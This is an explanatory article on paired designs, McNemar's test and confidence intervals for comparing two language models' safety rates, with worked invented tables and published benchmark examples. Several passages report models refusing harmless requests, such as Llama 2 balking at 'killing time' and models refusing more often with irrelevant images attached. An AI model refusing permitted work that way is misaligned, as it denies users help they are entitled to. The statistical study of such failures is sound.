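# Paired designs and significance tests for comparing two models' safety rates

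## Two models, one set of prompts: rates, pairs and the four-cell table

In a paired comparison, two language models, or two versions of one model, answer the same prompts so that an analyst can compare their results prompt by prompt. Developers usually publish safety test results as one percentage per model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, gives the share of harmful requests that the model handled harmlessly as 94.67%, slightly below the 96.34% for the company's previous release, Claude Opus 5. The gap might reflect a lasting difference between the models or chance in which prompts were used. Knowing which prompts each model failed on, as well as the two percentages, would help an analyst decide between these explanations.

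### Safety rates

A safety rate is the share of prompts on which a model produces a defined safety outcome. For example, the harmful-response rate is the share of harmful prompts to which a model gives an answer the grader counts as harmful. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts a model refuses.

*XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts that change a few words of the safe ones. One contrast is between killing a Python process, which means stopping a running computer program, and killing a person. A model over-refuses if it declines to explain how to stop the program, and gives a harmful response if it explains how to kill a person.

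To get from answers to a rate, a grader reads each answer and gives it a label. The grader may be a person, as in XSTEST, or another language model. The analyst then turns the label into a number, 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else, and the rate is the average of those numbers:

rate = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Here xᵢ is the 0 or 1 for prompt i, and n is the number of prompts. A model that fails on 20 of 400 harmful prompts has a harmful-response rate of 5.0%. Some developers publish the complement, where higher is better. Anthropic's harmless response rate of 94.67% corresponds to a harmful-response rate of 5.33%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate".

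Many answers are neither clear refusals nor clear compliance. Röttger and colleagues used three labels: full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. They tested Meta's Llama 2 with its original system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. It fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. In one partial refusal, it objected to "killing time" at an airport and then suggested pleasant ways to do so. Its over-refusal rate is therefore either 38% or 59.6%, depending on whether partial refusals count as refusals. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a comparison of refusals in English and Somali, has an "unclear" label and counts it as 0, meaning no refusal. On harmful requests, Anthropic's graders tend to flag partial refusals. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose and then described in detail how to make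 an injection safer. Many answers of this type actively discouraged drug use, but the evaluation still flagged them for the procedural detail. Any of these rules can be reasonable, but a comparison needs to fix one in advance and apply it to both models.

### The paired design

In a paired design, both models answer every prompt. The two outcomes on each prompt form a pair, and the analysis starts from these pairs. Medical researchers do much the same when they measure each patient's cholesterol before and after treatment and look at the change in each patient.

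The alternative is to give each model its own prompts. This is valid if the prompts are assigned at random, but it adds noise because some prompts are much more likely than others to make a model fail. For example, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 24 of the 25 XSTEST prompts that mention violence or theft in a safe context such as a video game, but only 3 of the 25 that ask for public information about public figures and institutions. Suppose that two equally cautious models each receive 250 prompts, and one happens to get ten more of the video-game kind and ten fewer of the public-information kind. At Llama 2's rates, that model would refuse about eight more prompts, so its over-refusal rate would be more than three percentage points higher.

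When both models answer the same list, an unlucky draw of hard prompts affects both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question whenever two models have answered the same ones. Averaging these differences gives the same result as subtracting one model's average from the other's, but the estimated uncertainty changes. The more the models tend to fail on the same prompts, the more pairing reduces that uncertainty.

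### The four-cell table

With yes/no outcomes, each pair has four possible results: both models fail, only the old one fails, only the new one fails, or neither fails. Counting the pairs with each result gives a four-cell table, which contains all the information from a single run of the two models about their relative failure rates.

Here are two invented examples. In each, an old and a new version of a model answer the same 400 harmful prompts.

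| | Table One | Table Two |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 8 | 1 |
| Old model only fails | 12 | 19 |
| New model only fails | 2 | 9 |
| Neither fails | 378 | 371 |
| All prompts | 400 | 400 |
| Old model's harmful-response rate | 20 of 400 (5.0%) | 20 of 400 (5.0%) |
| New model's harmful-response rate | 10 of 400 (2.5%) | 10 of 400 (2.5%) |

A developer who published only the rates would report 5.0% for the old version and 2.5% for the new in both cases. A reader would see that the harmful-response rate had halved but could not tell which table the rates came from.

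The tables describe rather different updates, though. In Table One, the new version fixes 12 of the old version's 20 failures and introduces 2 new ones, so 8 of its 10 failures were already known. In Table Two, the new version fixes 19 of the 20 but fails on 9 prompts that the old version handled safely, so 9 of its 10 failures are new. A safety team would want to read those nine answers regardless of how the overall rate changed.

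A pair is discordant if the two models' outcomes differ and concordant if they agree. In the formulas below, b is the number of prompts on which only the old model fails, c is the number on which only the new model fails, and n is the total number of prompts. The discordance rate is (b + c)/n, which is 14/400 or 3.5% in Table One and 28/400 or 7.0% in Table Two. The net difference in failure rates is (b − c)/n, which is 10/400 or 2.5 percentage points in both tables. This difference comes entirely from the discordant pairs, because prompts on which both models fail add equally to the two rates and prompts on which neither fails add nothing to either.

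Real data show the same pattern. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compares several models' responses to the same test items with and without tools. On MM-SafetyBench, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 146 items only without tools and 58 only with them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the counts were 183 and 95. Each model refused 88 fewer items with tools, but Opus changed its behaviour on 204 items and Gemini on 278. The paired design works the same way for two conditions of one model as for two models. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) applies it to models from different developers, counting the prompts on which one model's output was safe and the other's was not.

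### Null hypothesis, p-value, standard error and confidence interval

A net difference of 2.5 points might be a fluke of these 400 prompts. To test this, statisticians start from the null hypothesis, which assumes that there is no real difference. Here, that means the two models have the same harmful-response rate over all the prompts of interest. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. A small p-value means that such data would be surprising if the models were equally safe. It is often misread as the probability that they are equally safe. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

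The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically differ from the true value if someone repeated the study with fresh prompts. For a single rate r on n independent prompts, Miller gives it as √(r(1 − r)/n). In the invented tables, it is √(0.05 × 0.95/400), or about 1.1 percentage points, for the old model and about 0.8 percentage points for the new one.

A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 such studies. With a large enough sample, it extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. That gives roughly 2.9% to 7.1% for the old model and 1.0% to 4.0% for the new one.

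These two intervals overlap, but they ignore the pairing. The formula uses only each model's rate and the number of prompts, so it gives the same intervals for Table One and Table Two. An interval for the net difference, calculated from the differences on each prompt, is more useful here for judging whether the models are equally safe.

The formula also fails at rates of 0% and 100%, where it gives a standard error of zero, as though the result were certain. *SomaliBench Eval* reports two refusal rates of exactly 100% on 100 prompts. For those it uses the Wilson score interval instead, which gives a range of 96% to 100%. The 0% over-refusal rate that Anthropic reports for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt is also less certain than a standard error of zero would imply.

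### These prompts, or prompts like these

An analyst can use the same four-cell table to ask whether the models differ on these exact prompts and, separately, whether they differ on the wider population of prompts that these represent.

The distinction is clearest when both models are deterministic, meaning that each always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Röttger and colleagues aimed for this when they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. Suppose that two deterministic models answer a fixed list of 400 prompts and produce Table One. Then the new model fails on ten fewer of those prompts than the old one, and that is simply a fact. Running the list again would give the same table, so there is no chance variation for a p-value to describe. (If answers vary from run to run, some uncertainty remains even on a fixed list.)

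Conclusions that go beyond these 400 prompts are uncertain because another equally suitable set would have given somewhat different counts. The standard errors above measure this prompt-sampling variation. Miller explicitly assumes that the questions are a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population".

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name the two targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. They work with tests of knowledge and reasoning, but the distinction also applies to safety rates. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, a summary of their work by the US National Institute of Standards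 and Technology (NIST). The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

Most readers of a safety rate probably want to know about more than the prompts tested. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, argues that people almost never care about the particular items in a benchmark and report the score because they expect it to generalise. But sometimes the exact prompts matter. OpenAI, for instance, checks new models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) from earlier rounds of testing. Nine new failures on a list like that matter whether or not they generalise.

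Safety prompts are rarely a random sample of any population, so a difference between two models on one list may not hold more widely. OpenAI built its main set of difficult conversations around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Its fixed set of jailbreak prompts comes from attacker models instructed to defeat past GPT models, so OpenAI expected the older models to do worse on it. A paired test on such a list could find a large, real difference, but that difference might be smaller on attacks designed against the new model.

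### What has to stay the same

A pair is informative only if nothing but the model changes within it, so both models need the same prompts, system prompt, settings and grader.

Changing the system prompt can shift a model's rate more than switching to another version does. When Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's original system prompt, the rate of full refusals on safe prompts fell from 38% to 14%. In Anthropic's figures, the system prompt reverses the order of two models. Without one, Fable 5.1 has a harmful-response rate of 5.33% and Opus 5 has a rate of 3.66%. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, Fable 5.1's rate is 0.47% and Opus 5's is 1.46%. Both comparisons are useful, but comparing one model's rate without a system prompt to the other's rate on claude.ai would be meaningless.

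Settings include the temperature, access to tools, any content filter and whether the model reasons at length before it answers. Sometimes the two models' settings can't be matched exactly. Anthropic averages results with and without such "thinking" for models that offer both, but Fable 5.1 always thinks, so its rate may be compared with another model's average over both modes. If there is a content filter, the analyst has to decide whether to compare the models with or without it. *Scam2Prompt* reports paired tests with and without the filter.

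A grader that errs differently on the two models creates a false difference that no paired test can remove. Suppose only the new model writes long, cautious answers, and the grader mistakes them for harmful ones. Each mistake on a prompt that the old model handled safely then goes into the "new model only" cell and looks like a real failure. Graders do disagree in practice. In *AfriGuard* (2026), two automatic evaluators gave different refusal rates for models' answers in African languages, perhaps partly because one could read longer texts without cutting them off.

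An old model's score from an old document is a poor baseline for a new model's score. OpenAI says that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with its latest ones. Anthropic notes that its figures for previous models shift with routine updates to its evaluations. It is safer to rerun the old model on the current prompts with the current grader, and to keep its answer to every prompt.

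## McNemar's test: using the prompts on which the models disagree

The same net difference comes from 14 discordant pairs in Table One and 28 in Table Two. McNemar's test uses these pairs to judge whether chance could explain a net difference, comparing b (only the old model fails) with c (only the new model fails). The test goes back to *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (McNemar, 1947), which gave two formulas for judging such a difference and pointed out that one had a chi-square equivalent.

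### Discordant pairs as coin tosses

Prompts that both models fail add equally to both failure rates. If those rates are equal, as the null hypothesis assumes, prompts that only the old model fails must be as common as prompts that only the new model fails. Each discordant pair is then like a fair coin toss, equally likely to be a failure by the old model only or by the new model only.

Call the number of discordant pairs m, so that m = b + c. Given m, b follows a binomial distribution with probability one half. The probability that exactly k of the m pairs are "old model only" is

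P(b = k) = C(m, k) / 2ᵐ

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. In Table One, 14 tosses came out 12 to 2. In Table Two, 28 tosses came out 19 to 9.

McNemar's test does not require the prompts to be equally hard. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, point out that giving each pair its own small table and combining the tables with the standard Mantel-Haenszel test is algebraically the same as McNemar's test. However, the test does require results on different prompts to be independent, and results on ten paraphrases of one request are not.

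### Four versions of the test

**Chi-square.** A binomial count with probability one half has a mean of m/2 and a standard deviation of √m/2. The distance of b from its mean, in standard deviations, is

z = (b − m/2) / (√m/2) = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Squaring this gives the usual form of the test:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

With enough discordant pairs, z is approximately normal, and χ² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The p-value is below 0.05 when χ² exceeds 3.84, the square of 1.96. χ² is 100/14, or 7.14, for Table One and 100/28, or 3.57, for Table Two.

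The continuity-corrected version of McNemar's test adjusts for using a smooth normal curve to approximate whole-number counts. Edwards proposed the correction in 1948. It subtracts 1 from the absolute difference between b and c before squaring: (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

The **exact** version of the test adds up binomial probabilities and needs no approximation. If each of the 14 disagreements in Table One is equally likely to go either way, the probability that two or fewer are "new model only" is (1 + 14 + 91)/16,384, or 0.0065. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.013.

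The **mid-p value** is the exact p-value with half weight on the observed result. It equals the two-sided exact p-value minus the probability of the observed split. In Table One, a split of exactly 12 to 2 has probability 91/16,384, or 0.0056, and the mid-p value is 0.007.

| Version | p-value, Table One (12 and 2) | p-value, Table Two (19 and 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.008 | 0.059 |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.016 | 0.089 |
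| Exact | 0.013 | 0.087 |
| Mid-p | 0.007 | 0.061 |

All four versions of the test give a significant result for Table One and a non-significant one for Table Two, although the published rates would be identical. The net difference is ten prompts in both tables, but a difference this large is less likely to arise by chance when the models disagree on 14 prompts than when they disagree on 28.

The 5% threshold exaggerates the contrast, though. A p-value of 0.059 is still some evidence that the new model is safer, and small changes in the counts can move a result across the threshold. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested in *The Uncontrolled Variable* whether attaching an irrelevant image to a harmless request makes a model more likely to refuse. With a line drawing attached, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 10 percentage points more often in one experiment (p = 0.021) and 9 points more often in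 a larger one (p = 0.064). They sensibly treat the model as close to unaffected and don't base a claim on the significant result.

When the imbalance is large, extra discordant pairs have less effect on whether the difference is significant. In the MM-SafetyBench comparison described earlier, chi-square is about 38 for Claude Opus 4.6 (146 against 58) and 28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (183 against 95), both far above the 3.84 cutoff.

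### Which version to use

The traditional advice is to use the chi-square version for large samples and the exact version for small ones, and a common rule of thumb sets the cutoff at 25 discordant pairs. Fagerland and colleagues checked this advice by calculating how often each version gives a false positive in 9,595 scenarios. The scenarios had 10 to 100 pairs, with success probabilities from 0 to 1 and varying degrees of association within pairs. The two true rates were equal in every scenario, so any significant result was a false positive. A well-calibrated test at the 5% level would produce a false positive about 5% of the time.

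The exact version's false-alarm rate averaged only 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%, but a test with so few false alarms also misses more real differences. The continuity-corrected version was similar, averaging 1.9%. The chi-square version averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though its highest rate was only 5.4%. Mid-p averaged 3.5% and stayed below 5% in every scenario.

The more conservative versions of the test need larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 25 percentage points (80% power), a study needed on average 42 pairs with the chi-square version, 43 with mid-p, 49 with the exact version and 50 with the continuity correction. Fagerland and colleagues recommend mid-p for any situation, and the chi-square version for analysts who can accept small but frequent breaches of the 5% level. They advise against the other two altogether. *TRIAGE*, a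 review of evaluation methods for clinical AI models, notes that analysts often prefer mid-p in small to moderate samples.

The exact version may be preferable when there are very few discordant pairs. The false-positive rates above are averages over all the numbers of discordant pairs that a study might have produced, including many too small for any significant result. An analyst who already has the data knows the number, and the false-positive rate for that number can be higher than the average. If there are four discordant pairs and all go the same way, χ² is 4.0 and the p-value is 0.046, although this would happen one time in eight if each pair were equally likely to go either way. If there are five and all go the same way, mid-p gives 0.031, although this would happen one time in sixteen.

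Mid-p is therefore a reasonable default for comparing safety rates, with the exact p-value reported beside it when a claim depends on only a few prompts. With hundreds of discordant pairs, the four versions give nearly the same p-value. The analyst should choose a version before seeing the results, because in a borderline case the choice can determine whether the difference is significant. In an example from Fagerland and colleagues, 16 of 161 myeloma patients changed in one direction and 6 in the other, which gives a p-value of 0.033 with the chi-square version and 0.053 with the exact one.

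### Models that rarely fail

If all m discordant pairs favor the same model, the two-sided exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ. Five pairs give 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so the test cannot reach 0.05 with fewer than six discordant pairs. If one pair favors the other model, the minimum rises to nine, because a 7-to-1 split gives 0.070 and an 8-to-1 split gives 0.039.

The minimum applies no matter how many prompts the models answered. Suppose an old model fails on 5 of 1,000 harmful prompts and its successor fails on none. The harmful-response rate has fallen from 0.5% to zero, the best possible result, but the exact p-value is still 0.0625.

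Developers now report rates in this range, such as Anthropic's 0.47% for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai. At that rate, a model would fail on about two of 400 prompts. If its successor failed on none, there would be two discordant pairs and an exact p-value of 0.5. The list would need nearly 1,300 prompts before we could expect even six failures from the old model, and the successor would have to fix all six without adding any for the difference to be significant.

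When the old model hardly ever fails, the new model has almost no room to do significantly better, though it can easily do significantly worse. If the old model fails on none of the 400 prompts and the new one fails on six, the two-sided p-value is 0.031. An analyst who decides in advance to test only for deterioration can use a one-sided test, which needs only five such failures to reach significance.

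More prompts or harder ones would help. A list on which both models fail often will usually produce more discordant pairs, but the measured difference between the models then describes their performance on hard prompts rather than in ordinary use.

### Whether concordant pairs carry information

In Table One, 386 of the 400 pairs are concordant, and McNemar's test ignores all of them. That seems wasteful, and an intuitive objection is that 378 prompts on which neither model failed must count for something. The argument for ignoring them runs as follows:

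1. The two failure rates are equal exactly when the two kinds of discordant pair are equally common.
2. Whether they are equally common depends only on the share of discordant pairs, over the whole population of prompts, in which the old model is the one that fails. Equal rates mean a share of one half.
3. Given the number of discordant pairs, the way they split depends on that share alone. The number of concordant pairs has no further effect on the split.
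4. So concordant pairs carry no information about whether the rates differ, or in which direction.

The first two premises are arithmetic. The third is also true, but it treats the number of discordant pairs as fixed, and another study of the same size would have produced a different number. Suissa and Shuster devised an exact "unconditional" test that does not fix this number. It considers every table that n pairs could have produced, so it also uses the concordant pairs.

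In practice, this changes little. For the 161 myeloma patients, Fagerland and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0342 from the unconditional test and 0.0347 from the mid-p test. In a study of 21 children with only eight discordant pairs, the p-values were 0.035 and 0.039. The argument therefore holds up well as a claim about the direction of a change.

It fails for the size of the change. The net difference in percentage points is (b − c)/n, and n includes every concordant pair. Another way to write it is

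(b − c)/n = (b − c)/(b + c) × (b + c)/n

The first factor measures how lopsided the discordant pairs are, and McNemar's test assesses only this factor. The second factor is the discordance rate, which an analyst cannot calculate without counting the concordant pairs. In Table One, the product is 0.714 × 3.5%, or 2.5 percentage points.

Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, includes an example with the same discordant counts, 12 and 2, among only 50 pairs. McNemar's test gives the same p-value as for Table One, but the net difference is 20 percentage points, eight times as large, so a safety team would treat the two results very differently.

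The objection about the 378 safe prompts is therefore correct as far as the size of the difference is concerned. In the extreme case, there are no discordant pairs, and the chi-square formula becomes 0/0 and gives no result. Yet 400 concordant pairs are good evidence that any difference is small. One of Newcombe's methods gives a 95% interval from −0.9 to +0.9 percentage points for 400 concordant pairs, compared with −6.6 to +6.6 for 54.

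### An interval for the net difference

A confidence interval for the net difference complements the p-value because it shows how large or small the change might be. The simplest one starts from the paired standard error:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error is 0.93 percentage points for Table One and 1.32 for Table Two. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 0.7 to 4.3 points for Table One and from −0.1 to 5.1 for Table Two.

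Newcombe found that this simple interval performs poorly in small samples. Across 9,100 combinations of conditions with 10 to 100 pairs, 95% intervals contained the true difference only 85% of the time on average. The interval has zero width when there are no discordant pairs, and it can extend beyond 100 percentage points.

Another traditional method takes an exact interval for the split of the discordant pairs and multiplies it by the observed discordance rate, as if that rate were known with certainty. It did even worse, with average coverage of 78%, because it ignores the uncertainty in the number of concordant pairs. This is the clearest evidence that the concordant pairs matter when estimating the size of the difference.

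Newcombe recommends several alternatives, and the easiest to compute builds on the Wilson score interval for each model's own rate. For Table One, the Wilson intervals are 3.3% to 7.6% for the old model and 1.4% to 4.5% for the new one. Let L be the distance from the old model's rate down to its lower limit, 1.74 points, and U the distance from the new model's rate up to its upper limit, 2.04 points. The lower limit for the net difference D is then

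D − √(L² − 2φLU + U²)

The upper limit instead uses the old model's upper distance and the new model's lower one. Here φ is the correlation between the two models' outcomes across prompts, which Newcombe adjusts slightly towards zero when it is positive. The adjusted correlation is 0.51 in Table One and zero in Table Two. A higher correlation gives a narrower interval. The method's coverage averaged 97% and was 90% at worst.

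Tango's score interval is another good choice. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* explains that the interval comes from the same function as a standard test for paired proportions, so the two agree. For a difference of zero, the test reduces to McNemar's chi-square, and the 95% interval excludes zero exactly when χ² exceeds 3.84.

| 95% interval for the net difference, in percentage points | Table One | Table Two |
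|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.7 to 4.3 | −0.1 to 5.1 |
| Newcombe | 0.6 to 4.7 | −0.2 to 5.3 |
| Tango | 0.8 to 4.7 | −0.1 to 5.3 |

With 400 prompts, the methods differ little. The intervals for the two tables also overlap almost completely, so the tables provide similar evidence even though only one result is significant at the 5% level. Both are compatible with an improvement of one to four points. Newcombe complained in 1998 that the most widely used software offered no adequate way to compute such intervals. R users can now compute them with the ratesci package, described in *Paired contrasts*.

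Developers should report b and c whichever test and interval they choose. With these two counts, n and either model's rate, a reader can rebuild the four-cell table, rerun any version of the test and calculate any of these intervals. The ratio b/c, which is 6 in Table One, is also an odds ratio that readers can compare with the output of a regression model.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-VL-8B refused more harmless requests with an image attached simply because the image made the input longer. They padded the text of 100 prompts with filler to match the length of the image. The model refused 54% of the prompts both with the longest padding and without it, even though its response to 16 prompts changed, 8 in each direction (exact p = 1.00). When they compared the padded text with a blank image of equal length, 33 prompts changed towards refusal with the image and 1 changed away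 from it (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹), so length could not explain the effect.

### Seven models compared in pairs

*Scam2Prompt* applies McNemar's test to every pair of models in a set of seven released in 2025. Each model received the same 1,377 requests for code, worded as a software developer might write them. A model failed on a prompt if its code contained a web address that at least one of three security services flagged as malicious. If a content filter blocked the answer, the prompt counted as safe.

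The list was deliberately hard. It consisted of prompts that had already led four earlier models to produce malicious code, so the failure rates do not represent everyday use. But the difficulty also produced plenty of discordant pairs. Between the two safest models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, there were 307. GPT-5 alone failed on 216 prompts and Gemini alone on 91, which gives

χ² = (216 − 91)² / (216 + 91) = 50.9

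The net difference is 9.1 percentage points, and the paired standard error gives an interval of about 6.6 to 11.5 points. Gemini was clearly safer overall on this list, but GPT-5 was safer on 91 prompts.

The seven models make 21 pairs. The test, run without a continuity correction, found a significant difference in 18 of them.

| Model | Prompts with malicious code | Rate | Models not significantly different |
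|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 178 | 12.9% | None |
| GPT-5 | 303 | 22.0% | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 472 | 34.3% | None |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 597 | 43.4% | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 612 | 44.4% | Grok Code Fast 1, Qwen3-Coder |
| Qwen3-Coder | 628 | 45.6% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 651 | 47.3% | Qwen3-Coder |

The result is a partial ordering of the models. The top three places are clear. Among the other four, each model differs significantly from all but its immediate neighbours. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash is significantly safer than DeepSeek (χ² = 8.59), but Qwen3-Coder, which ranks between them, does not differ significantly from either Gemini 2.5 Flash (χ² = 1.54) or DeepSeek (χ² = 3.55).

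These results are consistent, because models that are "not significantly different" may still differ, and two small gaps can add up to one that the test detects. But *Scam2Prompt*'s introduction is too simple when it ranks the last four models as roughly equal, since three of the six pairs among them differ significantly in the paper's own tests.

The comparison of Gemini 2.5 Flash with DeepSeek also shows why separate intervals for each model can mislead. *Scam2Prompt* reports a 95% interval of 41.8% to 47.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 44.6% to 49.9% for DeepSeek. These intervals overlap, and a test that treated the models' answers as independent samples would give a p-value of about 0.14, while McNemar's test gives 0.003. The published totals and chi-square value imply that DeepSeek alone failed on 108 prompts and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone on 69.

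With 21 tests at the 5% level, though, about one would be significant by chance even if all seven models were equally safe. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.0024. Every comparison involving one of the three safest models easily remains significant, but the difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek falls just short. An analyst could also begin with Cochran's Q, an extension of McNemar's test that tests for any difference among all seven models at once.

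## How item-level correlation changes statistical power

Item-level correlation measures how much two models tend to fail on the same prompts. For yes/no outcomes it is the phi coefficient, φ, also used in Newcombe's interval. It is positive if the models share more failures than expected by chance, zero if their failures are unrelated, and negative if each model tends to fail where the other does not. It explains why Table One and Table Two give different results, and it greatly affects how many prompts a comparison needs.

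### The variance of a difference

Variance measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average, and covariance measures how far two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Let A be the old model's outcome on a prompt and B the new model's, with 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Dividing this by the number of prompts and taking the square root gives the standard error of the net difference. If each model answered its own random set of prompts, the covariance would be zero and only the first two terms would remain.

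When each outcome is 0 or 1, the correlation between the two models' outcomes and the variance of their paired difference depend on three shares: the old model's failure rate p₁, the new model's failure rate p₂, and the share of prompts on which both fail, p₁₂.

Var(A) = p₁(1 − p₁)

Var(B) = p₂(1 − p₂)

Cov(A, B) = p₁₂ − p₁p₂

φ = Cov(A, B) / √(Var(A) × Var(B))

The product p₁p₂ is the share of prompts on which both models would fail if their failures were independent. For failure rates of 5.0% and 2.5%, that is 0.125%, or an average of 0.5 prompts in a set of 400. Both models fail on 8 prompts in Table One, which is far more than 0.5. In Table Two, they both fail on only 1.

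The discordance rate gives the same variance by a shorter route. On any prompt, A − B is 1 if only the old model fails, −1 if only the new one fails, and 0 if they agree. Its square is therefore 1 on every discordant pair and 0 elsewhere, so the average square is the discordance rate, d. Since a variance is the average square minus the square of the average,

Var(A − B) = d − D²

where D is the net difference. For Table One this is 0.035 − 0.025², or 0.0344, and the first formula gives the same number.

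| | Table One | Table Two |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which both models fail | 8 | 1 |
| Item-level correlation | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Variance of the difference, ignoring pairing | 0.0719 | 0.0719 |
| Variance of the difference, paired | 0.0344 | 0.0694 |
| Unpaired standard error (points) | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Paired standard error (points) | 0.93 | 1.32 |

Pairing removes about half the variance in Table One, as much as doubling the number of prompts would, but less than 4% in Table Two.

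Miller gave what seems to be the first full account of this for language-model evaluations. One of the formulas there needs only each model's own standard error and the correlation:

paired SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2φ × SE₁ × SE₂)

Miller recommends that developers publish the correlation along with the difference and its standard error. With the correlation, a reader could work out the paired standard error from the two models' ordinary error bars.

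### Why overlapping intervals do not settle a comparison

The single-model intervals for the invented data were 2.9% to 7.1% for the old model and 1.0% to 4.0% for the new one. For Table One, the difference could not easily be chance, although many readers would conclude that it could because these intervals overlap.

Two such intervals overlap unless the net difference exceeds 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂), which is 3.7 points for standard errors of 1.09 and 0.78 points. To be significant, the difference must exceed 2.6 points in a test that treats the models' answers as independent samples, but only 1.8 points in the paired test in Table One. The actual difference is 2.5 points, so it is significant only in the paired test.

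The overlap rule is so strict because it uses SE₁ + SE₂, which is the standard error Miller's formula gives for a correlation of −1. Waiting for the intervals to separate in effect assumes that the two models fail on opposite prompts. Intervals that do not overlap are therefore good evidence of a difference, whatever the correlation, but overlapping intervals leave the question open, as with Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek in *Scam2Prompt*.

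Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives another example, using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of the problems, the gap between them must be about 11 percentage points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison, and about 8 in a typical paired one. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gave only unpaired intervals of around 7 points for each model, which left many of its comparisons undecided.

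### Is pairing free power?

Miller describes pairing as a "free" reduction in variance. Developers usually give both models the same prompts anyway. Some prompts are harder than others for almost any model, so the models' outcomes should correlate positively. If they do, the covariance term reduces the standard error without requiring more answers.

If the two variances are equal, the proportion of variance saved is the correlation itself. A correlation of 0.5 saves half. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at one third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but this is a slip. The variances there are 1/12 each and the covariance is 1/24, so the result should be 1/12. The example's estimate that an evaluation needs 969 questions to detect a difference of three points falls to about 727.)

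Chandrahas (2026) relies on the same argument in *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results. Chandrahas used the library to reanalyse nine models' published scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge. Only the total scores were public, so the significance test had to be unpaired. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Chandrahas argues that a paired test could only have lowered that number, assuming that question difficulty correlates positively across models.

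That assumption is reasonable for a knowledge test, but there is reason to doubt it after a safety update. Suppose a developer trains the new version to respond safely to the prompts the old version failed. This removes the failures that the two versions would have shared. If the training also changes the model's behaviour elsewhere, new failures appear on prompts that the old version handled safely. The results then resemble Table Two, where the correlation is close to zero and pairing adds almost no statistical power.

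A negative correlation would make the paired standard error larger than the unpaired one, but only slightly when failures are rare. At failure rates of 5.0% and 2.5%, the lowest possible correlation is −0.04, which occurs when the models share no failures. That correlation raises the standard error from 1.34 to 1.36 percentage points.

The effect can be larger on a list that mixes harmful and harmless prompts and counts both harmful answers and needless refusals as failures. Strict models tend to fail on the harmless prompts and permissive models on the harmful ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found this trade-off across eight safety benchmarks. Models that scored well on refusing the harmful requests in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to score badly on answering the harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and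 −0.77.

Negative correlation between two models' failures can make the paired standard error larger than the unpaired one. Suppose a test has 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. A strict old model refuses 80 of the harmless prompts and never gives a harmful answer. A permissive new model answers 60 of the harmful prompts and refuses none of the harmless ones. The correlation between their failures is −0.21, and the standard error of the difference in overall failure rates is 2.9 percentage points paired and 2.7 unpaired. The paired figure is correct because the unpaired formula leaves out the covariance. Analysing the two kinds of failure separately would be better still, since an overall rate hides the trade-off between them.

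Random variation in a model's answers also weakens the correlation. If each prompt has the same failure probability for both models, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, single answers from the two models correlate at only one third. The same prompts are hard for both models, but the rest of the variation is chance in each model's answer. Averaging several answers per prompt recovers some of the lost correlation.

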